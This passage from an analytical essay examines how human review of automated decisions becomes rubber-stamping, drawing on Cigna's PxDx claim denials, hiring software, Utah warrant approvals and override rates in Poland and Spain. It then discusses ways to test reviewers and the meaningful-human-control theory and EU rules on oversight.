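Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, reviewed claims much faster. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that the doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The system uses a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that justify each one. When a doctor sends a bill, software compares the diagnosis code with the list. Cigna pays if they match, and otherwise the software marks the claim for denial as not medically necessary. Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so these claims went to Cigna's medical directors. Former employees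 said that the directors signed the denials in batches without opening a patient's file, and one told ProPublica that signing 50 took only 10 seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours, which one doctor could work in two and a half weeks. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 145 doctors for the two months. One medical director signed 121,000 of the denials, which at ten minutes each would have taken her about 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Even 1.2 seconds probably overstates how long anyone thought about a claim, since a doctor who signs fifty at once may not have looked at any of them.

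One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician with persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor had apparently looked at the records and still got it wrong, so a longer first review might also have ended in a refusal, but it would have given van Terheyden a chance of avoiding the appeals.

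Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, or 15,000 of the 300,000. But in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, patients appeal about one in five denials of advance approval, and about 80% of those denials are overturned, according to a congressional letter that ProPublica reported in May 2023. Those patients are still waiting for treatment, while a PxDx denial leaves patients with a bill of perhaps a few hundred dollars, which many will pay rather than appeal.

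### Why Cigna used to pay

Before PxDx, Cigna had often paid such claims without reviewing them either. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse screened the claim and a doctor reviewed it, cost a few hundred dollars to process. Paying for a cheap test cost less. Requiring a doctor to review each denial therefore protected patients even when no doctor saw their claims, because it made denials expensive.

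Batch signatures removed the expense of having doctors review each claim. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and it later did. It had been paying every claim for this test, and it estimated that the change would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denied claim. If a proper review had cost $200 per denial, the reviews would have cost almost $3.6 million, more than the saving. At that cost, the change would have saved money only if the doctors did not read the files.

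### What Cigna says its doctors do

In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a process for paying doctors faster. Cigna's website says the company uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and pays 94% of these claims automatically, and that the ones it denies make up less than 1% of all its claims. The check happens after treatment, so it doesn't cause anyone to go without care. The patient's doctor can resubmit the claim with a corrected code, and doctors in Cigna's network should not pass the bill on to the patient.

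These points reduce the harm of a wrong denial, but most are irrelevant to whether a doctor considered the claim. Cigna's statement that PxDx matches codes and uses no artificial intelligence is probably true, but it is also irrelevant, because a list of codes can settle a claim as automatically as a more sophisticated program.

Cigna does address the review itself in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit over PxDx summarise their positions. The company calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but does not give another. It says its medical directors look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial.

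One can test this without knowing the true average. The medical director with 121,000 denials had about 350 working hours in those two months, or about ten seconds per claim if she did nothing else. In that time a doctor can perhaps confirm that a code is missing from a list, which the software has already done, but she can't find out why a colleague ordered the test. The calculation assumes that the spreadsheet counted denials, as former Cigna doctors told ProPublica. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

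### The lawsuit over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They cite their insurance plans, under which a medical director decides what is medically necessary, and a California law that lets only a licensed physician or other competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna (2025) admits in its formal answer that it has used PxDx to determine medical necessity, but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

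Cigna had asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it kept its promise because doctors approved the denials. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge wrote that a plan that promises a decision by a medical director does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a court has to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the court decided that such a review would break the promise, but not whether Cigna's doctors reviewed claims this way.

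The same order dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatments. It also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the PxDx claims, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer had declared that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter and that Cigna had never sent one to these three, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Like the German claimants who sued SCHUFA, they could not see how the company they were suing had handled their cases.

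The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) removed a fourth plaintiff in August, leaving two. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other patients, with written arguments on that request continuing until March 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. Cigna's documents should eventually show how long the doctors took, which outsiders now know only from a leaked spreadsheet.

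### Selective review in hiring

Cigna's doctors treated all PxDx denials alike, but a reviewer who is short of time can also read some cases properly and rubber-stamp the rest. The hiring manager does this kind of selective review when she reads the green candidates and rejects the red ones at a glance. Her case comes from *Recruitment rewired*, which the ICO, the UK regulator, published in March 2026 after gathering evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026.

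Most of these employers thought their software only supported managers' decisions. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers. It concluded that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, and so had not put the required safeguards in place. The employers had volunteered to talk to a regulator, so they were probably more careful than most, and the ICO did not audit them. It therefore cannot say how common this is across the economy.

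The managers' behaviour follows from the size of the caseload. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. At 12 minutes each, reading them all would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. Suppose the software marks 1,000 candidates green. A manager can read those applications in 200 hours and will very likely find 100 good people among them. Reading the other 9,000 would take nine times as long and might improve the final choice only slightly, so an employer that simply wants to fill its posts has little reason to do it.

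For candidates, this arrangement puts human attention in the wrong place. It gives a human decision to people the software favoured, who have the least reason to complain, but not to people it marked red, whose answers it may have misread. The ICO saw the conflict between efficiency and meaningful involvement most clearly when employers were rejecting people.

Selective review also gives the manager a misleading picture of the software. She learns that it overrated a weak green candidate when she interviews him, but she never meets the strong candidates it underrated. So she may come to believe that the software is seldom unfair, because the people it was unfair to are among the 9,000.

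Some employers have dropped even the glance. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Candidates marked red by these employers' systems are hardly worse off than the manager's, who get only a glance.

### Haste without AI

People sign papers unread even when no software has recommended anything. In 2010 it emerged that employees of large American mortgage companies had been signing thousands of foreclosure affidavits a month, swearing to the facts of files they had not read. Someone who signs 8,000 a month, or 400 on each of 20 working days, has 72 seconds for each, the same as the loan officer. No algorithm was advising these employees, who had far more documents than they could read.

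Judges also approve search warrants quickly, and researchers have measured how long they take. American police generally need a judge's approval to search a home, and in Utah they apply through an electronic system. A judge who is satisfied clicks a small green thumbs-up, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2018). de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants*, analysed about 33,500 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. The system recorded to the second when a judge first opened each application and when the judge decided.

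The median review took 183 seconds, and 3,684 reviews took a minute or less. Judges approved 93% of the applications on first submission and 98% eventually. These approval rates alone are weak evidence of careless review, because the legal standard is fairly low and the police know what it requires. The review times are stronger evidence, because a judge who reads everything should take longer over ten pages than over two, and de Figueiredo and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between word count and review time. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026), de Figueiredo says this suggests "a perfunctory reading".

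Utah's judiciary disputes the study. It told KSL NewsRadio that the underlying data contain errors and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on a warrant (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). Both figures can be right. If a judge spends three minutes on each of nine warrants and 93 minutes on a tenth, the median is three minutes and the average is 12. The researchers' averages were also far above their medians, partly because some judges presumably opened an application and then did something else. But the difference between medians and averages does not settle whether the data contain errors.

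It is less clear that caseload explains the judges' haste. By January 2020 the police were submitting about 42 applications a day. Utah has eight judicial districts, usually with one judge on call in each, so each judge would get about five a day, which would take an hour at 12 minutes each. Busy districts get more, and the judge on call also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and bail, often at night. Still, a study of 84 warrant proceedings published in 1985, long before electronic applications, found a median time of two minutes and 12 seconds. Judges may be quick partly because they trust the officers and hear from nobody else. The foreclosure affidavits are better evidence of the effect of volume alone.

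### How one officer ends up with 400 cases

A bank would reach a caseload of 400 applications a day per officer gradually. Suppose it starts with ten officers, who check 40 each at 12 minutes apiece. The bank then introduces software that proposes a decision, and the officers agree with it nearly every time. A manager looking for savings thinks ten people are too many for this work, so the bank keeps five, who have six minutes per application. A year later it keeps only one, who has 72 seconds. After each cut, the remaining staff still finish the day's applications by the evening.

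In an office without such software, cutting nine of ten officers would produce a backlog within days. Applicants would complain, and the bank would have to hire people again. With the software, an officer can keep up with almost any caseload by reading less, so the manager never sees a backlog that would show the bank has too few officers.

The sources on Cigna and recruitment support parts of this story. Alan Muney, the doctor who led PxDx's design, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. The ICO observes that recruitment tools are explicitly designed to reduce human labour. But Muney was describing staff Cigna avoided hiring, and the ICO did not follow any employer's workforce over time. It is therefore plausible that repeated cuts wear a review down in this way, but these sources do not document it.

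There is firmer evidence that procedures bring more cases when they take less work. Police in Utah submitted 26.75 warrant applications a day in 2017 and 42.20 in January 2020, an increase of 58%. De Figueiredo and colleagues suspect that the increase came partly from electronic applications, which save officers time, and partly from the growing amount of digital evidence to search for. Cigna had been paying all the claims for the nerve test, so PxDx created denials that would not otherwise have existed. Automating part of a decision may thus give a company's reviewers more to review while giving the company a reason to employ fewer of them.

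### Sending the hard cases to a person

The usual defence of such systems is that they save human attention for the cases that need it. Most decisions are easy, and an officer who spends 12 minutes on an obviously sound application could have spent them on somebody else's. In the earlier example of 400 decisions with 20 errors, an officer who checks 40 at random comes across two errors on average. If the software instead triages the cases by picking out the 40 decisions it rates least certain, and those include half of the errors, he comes across ten in the same eight hours, five times as many.

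Software can flag a case that is unusual or close to the cut-off, but it is much worse at detecting errors in its own data. The woman repaid her debt, but her record lists it as unpaid. People with unpaid debts are often bad risks, so nothing about her application looks doubtful, and the software's high confidence in its result does not help her.

Sorting by outcome would serve her better. Suppose 60 of the 400 decisions are refusals. The bank could let the software approve the other 340, which few applicants will regret, and have people check every refusal. At 12 minutes each, this takes 12 hours a day, the work of one and a half officers instead of ten. The same method saves little for an employer that will reject 9,900 of 10,000 job applicants. That employer has to pay for a great deal of reading or automate its rejections openly.

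PxDx sensibly sorted claims by outcome. If Cigna's 94% rate of automatic payment also held for the two months in the records, the software handled about five million claims and sent only the 300,000 mismatches to a doctor. The time saved should have gone into reading those files, but according to the former employees, the doctors signed them in batches. Triage gets hard cases more attention only if the organisation pays for the time to review them, and Cigna had introduced PxDx to save money.

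An organisation that still has too little time must decide what happens to the cases nobody reaches. Cigna used to pay cheap claims when reviewing them cost too much, but with PxDx it refused them. A bank whose officer can check only 40 of the day's 60 refusals could hold the other 20 until the next morning. The applicants would have to wait, and the bank would soon see from the backlog that one officer is not enough.

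## How to tell a real review from an empty one

The file shows an officer's name and a time whether he reviewed the case carefully or read nothing, so somebody has to measure the review to tell the difference. A bank can track how often the officer changes the software's answer, how long he takes, which files he opens, what he writes, and how many of his decisions are overturned on appeal. It can also test him by planting errors among his cases or by having someone else judge the same cases without seeing the software's output.

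The signs of a real review depend on the review's purpose. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the system's decisions. An officer who reads every file but is usually wrong when he disagrees with the system does not meet that definition. He may still have given each applicant the human decision she was legally entitled to, because she could have changed his mind. Most measures provide some evidence of an officer's attention or of his accuracy, but not both.

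### Override rates in Poland and Spain

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is easy to count, and a rate near zero looks like evidence of empty review. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, about a third fell into profile III and could apply for very little. Staff entered each person's answers and could change the resulting profile. The usual figure for these changes is about 0.6% of profiles, though another count puts them only at below 4%.

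GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of staff called the profiling tool useless in their everyday work, so they were not keeping its profiles out of admiration. Some treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to suit the person in front of them. Clerks could also influence the result when they filled in the questionnaire. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 preset answers, and a clerk who knew which answer led to which profile could pick accordingly without it appearing as an override. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind the system in 2018, and the government stopped using the system a year later.

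In Spain, police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers 35 questions, the software rates the risk on a five-point scale, and the rating determines how much protection she gets. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reports that officers keep the rating in 95% of cases. The figure comes from a 2014 study, so it predates the questionnaire the police introduced in 2019. Eticas also restates it as 95% of *officers* leaving the score alone, which is a different claim. Officers who each change one rating in twenty may all be thinking about their cases, but if one officer in twenty makes all the changes, most women get no review.

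VioGén officers can raise a rating but not lower it, presumably because the worst mistake is leaving a woman in danger unprotected. The 5% therefore leaves out every case in which an officer thought the rating was too high. Raising a rating also gives the police more work, because they must reassess a high-risk case within seven days but a low-risk case only every 60 days.

The other Spanish figure is weaker still, because it is one official's estimate. Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to estimate inmates' risk of reoffending, and about a hundred "validators" decide whether the estimated level is right. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, said in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the validators' decisions match the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". The department has not published a count.

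Much higher rates of disagreement do occur. According to a statement recorded by openparliament.ca (2023), which publishes Canadian parliamentary debates, a prison rating scale matched the inmate's final security level in 75% of cases. For Black offenders, staff chose a lower level than the scale in 16% of cases and a higher one in 9%. Canadian staff evidently feel free to disagree with the scale, but the figures do not show whether they were right to.

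### Two officers with the same override rate

Suppose the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The officer changes a share *d* of the wrong answers, and also a share *f* of the correct ones. If every answer is simply yes or no, then:

override rate = *e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

error rate after review = *e*·(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)·*f*

Each error the officer catches raises the override rate and lowers the error rate, while each correct answer he spoils raises both. The override rate adds up his good and bad changes without distinguishing them. For 2,000 applications and software that errs in 5% of them, four reviewers might do as follows:

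| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 100 | Correct answers spoiled, of 1,900 | Overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer (*d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.01) | 80 | 19 | 99 | 39 |
| Poor officer (*d* = 0.1, *f* = 0.047) | 10 | 89 | 99 | 179 |
| Clerk who changes every twentieth answer unread | 5 | 95 | 100 | 190 |
| Clerk who confirms everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The good officer and the poor one both override about 5% of the outputs, but the good officer cuts the error rate from 5% to about 2%, while the poor one raises it to about 9%. The bank would be better off with the clerk who confirms everything than with the poor officer, even though the poor officer's record looks much more like that of a real reviewer. If a regulator demanded a minimum override rate, a clerk might well meet it by changing every twentieth answer.

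The override rate does limit how good a review can have been. An officer cannot correct more errors than the number of changes he makes, so the share of errors he catches (*d*) is at most the override rate divided by the error rate (*e*). If the Polish software was wrong about 5% of people and staff changed 0.6% of profiles, they corrected at most 12% of the errors, leaving aside what they did through the questionnaire. If they changed 4%, they could have corrected up to 80%, so the uncertainty about the Polish override rate matters a great deal.

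This only works if somebody knows *e*, and it is hard to define an error in a prediction. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 report in which RisCanvi had rated 77% of the inmates who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not reoffend as low risk. About 82% of its predictions of reoffending turned out wrong. These figures imply that rating and outcome disagreed for about 41% of inmates. Validators who changed 5% of the ratings could have corrected at most one in eight of those mismatches. But if an inmate with a 30% risk of reoffending does not reoffend, the rating was not necessarily wrong, and a validator who left it unchanged may have been right.

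An auditor can tell whether review lowers the error rate without knowing *e*. It does exactly when more than half of the overrides are correct, so she could recheck just those 99. She would find that 80 of the good officer's were right and only ten of the poor officer's. To find out what they missed, she would also have to sample the answers they confirmed. About one in 95 of the good officer's confirmed answers is wrong, so she would need to read hundreds of files to estimate his misses at all well.

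### Time, files and written reasons

Review times are most useful for showing that a real review could not have happened. AEPD gives the example of a reviewer who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day, which would mean reading about 21 pages a minute. As with Cigna's doctors, that is too little time for a real review.

A long review time doesn't prove that the review was real, because the officer may have left the file open while doing something else. A short one isn't always suspicious either, since an officer can properly refuse an applicant with no income in half a minute. It helps to check whether the officer spends more time on longer files, as de Figueiredo and colleagues did with Utah's search warrants.

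Logs of the files a reviewer opened can show whether he could have noticed a particular mistake. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm or can get it. In one of its examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist appointment that day. A reviewer whose log shows that he opened only the performance dashboard probably could not have known about the appointment.

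A reviewer who opened the calendar may still not have looked at the right day. A log can also make a good review look thin. A loan officer who phones the applicant to ask about the old debt learns more than a colleague who clicks through six documents, but the system may record only that the loan officer opened one file.

Written reasons are most convincing when they contain a fact that the software did not have, such as the date on the applicant's receipt. They used to be good evidence of a real review because somebody had to read the file to write them, but a language model can now produce a paragraph about the applicant's job, debt and receipt in seconds. An auditor would do better to question the officer about a case he decided that morning, without warning him or letting him use his notes.

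Asking for reasons can also put sound judgement at a disadvantage. AP gives the example of an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has scored the candidate 9 based on the cover letter. The interviewer may be right, but her impression is harder to express than a score, and she may start to doubt it. If the employer counts only well-argued disagreements as real review, interviewers will tend to accept the algorithm's score.

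### Denials that nobody appeals

Appeals bring in someone other than the original reviewer, and American health insurers have to report the results. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for approval before treatment, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

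That makes about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. The reversals amount to only about 9% of all denials, so they are weaker evidence of bad first decisions than they seem. Nobody retested the other 3.6 million. The share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if all of those were correct, to 98%, if all were mistaken, and the appeal figures alone cannot narrow this range. Even if only one in ten of the unappealed denials was wrong, there would be about 360,000 of them, nearly as many as the reversals.

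A reversal does not prove that the first reviewer was careless. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the necessary documents, so the reviewer could have read everything submitted and correctly denied it. The figures also include all denials, whether or not software was involved.

A low reversal rate is reassuring only if somebody independent hears the appeals, because an insurer that rubber-stamps its own denials will also report very few reversals. Centene overturned 95.5% of the denials that patients appealed, and Kaiser overturned 51.0%. Kaiser's first decisions may be better, or it may be less willing to reverse them. Kaiser is also hard to compare with other insurers because its patients appealed only 1.6% of denials, against 19.9% at CVS, and because it generally runs its own hospitals, which is unusual.

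A regulator could get the missing information about people who did not appeal by sending a random sample of their denials, with the full medical records, to doctors who do not work for the insurer. It could not use insurers' current reports to do this by type of treatment, because they give totals for each contract, which usually covers several plans. In 2026, the federal agency that runs Medicare began a pilot to collect figures by plan and service.

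### Testing the reviewer

When the auditor plants errors, she knows the right answers in advance. She invents applicants, attaches a wrong software output to some of them, mixes them in with the officer's real cases, and counts how many of the wrong outputs he corrects. This measures *d* directly. The bank has to remove the invented cases before they affect anything, but no real applicant is at risk.

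Ten planted errors are enough to separate the two officers in the table. The good one would catch eight on average and the poor one would catch one. The chance that the good officer catches fewer than five is less than 1%, as is the chance that the poor one catches five or more. Telling apart officers with closer catch rates takes more cases. If an officer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, his true catch rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%.

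The test also needs cases in which the software is right, or an officer who rejected every output would get a perfect score. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A missing zero in someone's income is easy to plant and to spot. The repaid debt is harder to spot because the officer finds out only if he asks the applicant. It is also harder to plant, because the auditor has to arrange for someone to answer the phone as the invented applicant.

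A blind comparison shows how much the score influences the officer. The bank has an officer decide a random sample of applications without seeing the score, while the ordinary process still produces the decisions that count. In the earlier example, where the software erred in 5% of applications and the officer in 15%, an officer working alone would disagree with the software 18.5% of the time. If officers who see the score disagree with it only 1% of the time, the score is changing their answer in roughly one in six cases. This figure is close to what a court needs for the SCHUFA test, which asks how strongly a lender draws on a score.

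A strong influence doesn't prove rubber-stamping, since the officers may have read each file and then reasonably deferred to the score. The bank also needs to measure how often two officers disagree when both work without the score. If they disagree in 15% of cases, we can learn little from a similar rate of disagreement between an officer and the software.

Blind comparison also doesn't show who was right, unless the true answer eventually comes out. Researchers can get round this by using old cases whose outcomes are known. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, asked people to predict whether released prisoners would commit a new crime and return to prison, using a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. A bank can do the same with borrowers it accepted, but not with applicants it refused,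 since they never had a loan to repay.

Any of these results can go out of date. An officer who catches eight planted errors in his first month may catch three a year later, once he is used to the software being right. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continually assessing whether human control works, and warns that without such assessment, oversight could make things worse for the people affected.

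### Who holds the data, and how to cheat

The organisation whose review is in doubt holds nearly all the evidence. Eticas offered Spain's interior ministry a free, confidential audit of VioGén, but the ministry did not accept the offer or share the data. Eticas therefore worked from interviews and a public record of 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners. That record cannot show how police reviewed the ratings of women who survived. Two years later, a New York Times investigation, reprinted by The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), reported that the government had still not released comprehensive data on how well the system worked. RisCanvi had gone eleven years without an external audit when AlgorithmWatch asked about it.

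An organisation that does publish figures can improve them without improving its reviews:

| Measure | Who has the data | How a controller could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The controller | Have staff change a quota of borderline cases where little is at stake |
| Time per case | The controller | Disable the "confirm" button for the first three minutes |
| Reversals on appeal | The controller, and any outside body that hears appeals | Make appealing harder, or settle strong complaints before they count as appeals |
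| Files opened | The controller | Have the system open every document automatically |
| Written reasons | The controller, and the applicant if she receives them | Let software draft them |
| Planted errors | Whoever runs the test | Plant obvious errors, or let staff know when to expect them |
| Blind comparison | Whoever runs the test | Pick easy cases, or leave clues to the score in the file |

Gaming several of these measures at once is harder than gaming one. If a bank adds a three-minute delay to each review, its review times will hardly vary with the length of the file. If its staff override trivial cases to meet a quota, an auditor who rechecks the overrides will see that they are trivial.

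Very short review times and unopened files are good evidence that a review was empty, and a controller is unlikely to fake them because they count against it. The best evidence that a review was real comes from planted errors and blind comparisons, provided that an outsider chooses the cases and the staff do not know which ones they are. Override rates, reversal rates and written reasons are much weaker evidence on their own, though an authority can use them to decide where to look. The EDPS suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decisions are automated and treat the system accordingly. A 0.6% override rate would be a fair reason to start from that presumption, and the organisation could rebut it with test results if its software really was accurate enough to need so few overrides.

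Even good test results only describe an officer's work in general. If he catches 80% of errors, he misses one in five, and the case of the woman with the repaid debt may be one of those he misses. To find out whether he considered her application, a court would still have to check whether he opened the credit record, noticed the old debt, and called her.

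## Safeguards meant to keep human control meaningful

If a bank finds that its loan officers miss most of the software's errors, it could train the officers, hire more of them, hide the software's score until they have reached their own decision, or replace human review with better software. The right choice depends on what the officers are there to do. The most developed theory of the human reviewer's role comes from the debate about autonomous weapons.

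### From the fire button to the benefits office

In 2013 Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, called for "meaningful human control" over every individual attack by an autonomous weapon. Diplomats took up the phrase at UN talks in Geneva, probably because it was vague enough for states with very different views to accept. The word "meaningful" excludes rubber-stamping. Writing for Article 36 in 2016, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon.

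The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the phrase into a theory in 2018. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which a person controls what she does if her action comes from her own capacity to respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this account to systems of people and machines, and set two conditions.

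The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons pointed the other way, the result should change. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to know that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

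Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shows what the conditions mean for a benefits officer. Software compared people's tax records with the income they reported while claiming benefits, and often spread a year's income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and truthfully reported no income while she claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging would assign her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she would seem to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed. Officers were supposed to review such debts, but the EDPS reports that many sent the notices without properly checking the debts, under targets that rewarded volume.

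Whether this woman owes money should depend on what she earned while she was claiming. The software's answer did not depend on that, so the system failed the tracking condition. An officer who looked at her payslips and could cancel the debt would have corrected the error. He would also satisfy the tracing condition if he understood the averaging and knew he would have to answer for the notice. Nobody satisfies the tracing condition if the officer knows only that the screen shows a debt, his manager assumes he checks it, and the designers assume the manager understands the method.

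The theory does not specify whose reasons are relevant. A department that mainly wants to recover money could find that Robodebt tracked its reasons very well. For benefits, the statute provides an answer because it defines who is entitled to what. It is harder to determine which of a private insurer's reasons are relevant.

Neither condition requires a person to consider each case. A program that correctly applies a clear pension rule could satisfy both, as long as some official understands the program and is accountable for it. Meaningful human control therefore differs from a right to a human decision, because an organisation can maintain such control while automating every decision.

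### A gate or a switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human roles by what happens when the person does nothing. The role is constitutive if no decision can go out without the person, and corrective if the decision goes out anyway but the person can stop or change it.

Suppose a benefits office uses software that proposes suspending payments. In one version, an officer must approve each suspension. In another, the suspension takes effect at five o'clock unless the officer vetoes it. The two screens could look nearly identical, but when the officer has too many cases, the unreviewed suspensions wait in a backlog in the first version and take effect in the second.

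The bank's clerk has a constitutive role, since no refusal goes out without his click, but he contributes nothing. Baum and Laux therefore treat oversight as a corrective role with extra requirements. An overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. They argue that the test under Article 22, as worded, is only whether a human was part of the decision, while the test under the EU's AI Act is whether the overseer is effective, so the Act may protect people better.

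That is fair to the wording of Article 22, but less so to how regulators and courts read it, since they already require human involvement to be meaningful. An effective overseer might also spare hundreds of people a wrong refusal by watching error rates and shutting down a faulty program. The woman with the repaid debt would be safer on average, but nobody would have considered her application.

The person who signs off on each decision, such as a loan officer who signs every refusal, is often also supposed to notice when the software goes wrong. Baum and Laux warn that someone who helps run a process finds it hard to keep a critical distance from it. They suggest having someone independent look at the overall pattern. At a bank, a person outside the lending department could recheck a sample of the officers' decisions.

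### Laws that describe the review

Most of the requirements in Article 14 of the AI Act apply to the companies that supply high-risk systems. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must design a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities.

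A supplier can put a warning about automation bias on the screen, but it cannot stop a bank from giving one officer 400 cases a day. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, conclude that the Act's focus on suppliers does too little to address design and context as causes of the bias. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But the supplier may itself know too little about the system. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on hiring software built around another company's language model. They warn that missing technical information about such a model can make it hard for the employer to oversee the result.

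None of these duties apply yet to credit scoring or hiring. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

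The guidance from the Dutch data protection authority (AP) is more practical and consists largely of questions for organisations to ask themselves. In one example, monitoring software emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. She sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has shown her how to change it. The AP suggests presenting risk scores in neutral colours, because red implies guilt, and adding randomly chosen people to the list of those the software flagged, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone on it is suspicious. It also warns that monitoring reviewers can discourage them from disagreeing. In Poland, for example, a trainer told job centre staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

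The guidance is not binding. Several organisations asked about its legal status during the consultation, according to a summary of the replies, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). The announcement of the final version that July, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presented it as practical help. A regulator can still use such a document in its supervision. In a letter two weeks later, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP, 2025) asked the Dutch tax administration for a plan to ensure that people selected as risks face significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention. An annex to the letter, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, cites the guidance.

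The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The staff who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. A similar rule might have protected naviHealth's coordinators when they asked for longer stays.

Workers can also demand an explanation and a review of decisions that software took *or supported*, according to Equinet (2024), the network of European equality bodies, so a platform cannot escape these duties by adding a nominal reviewer. If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. A platform could still have an employee sign suspensions without reading them, but it would then have to defend them to the drivers.

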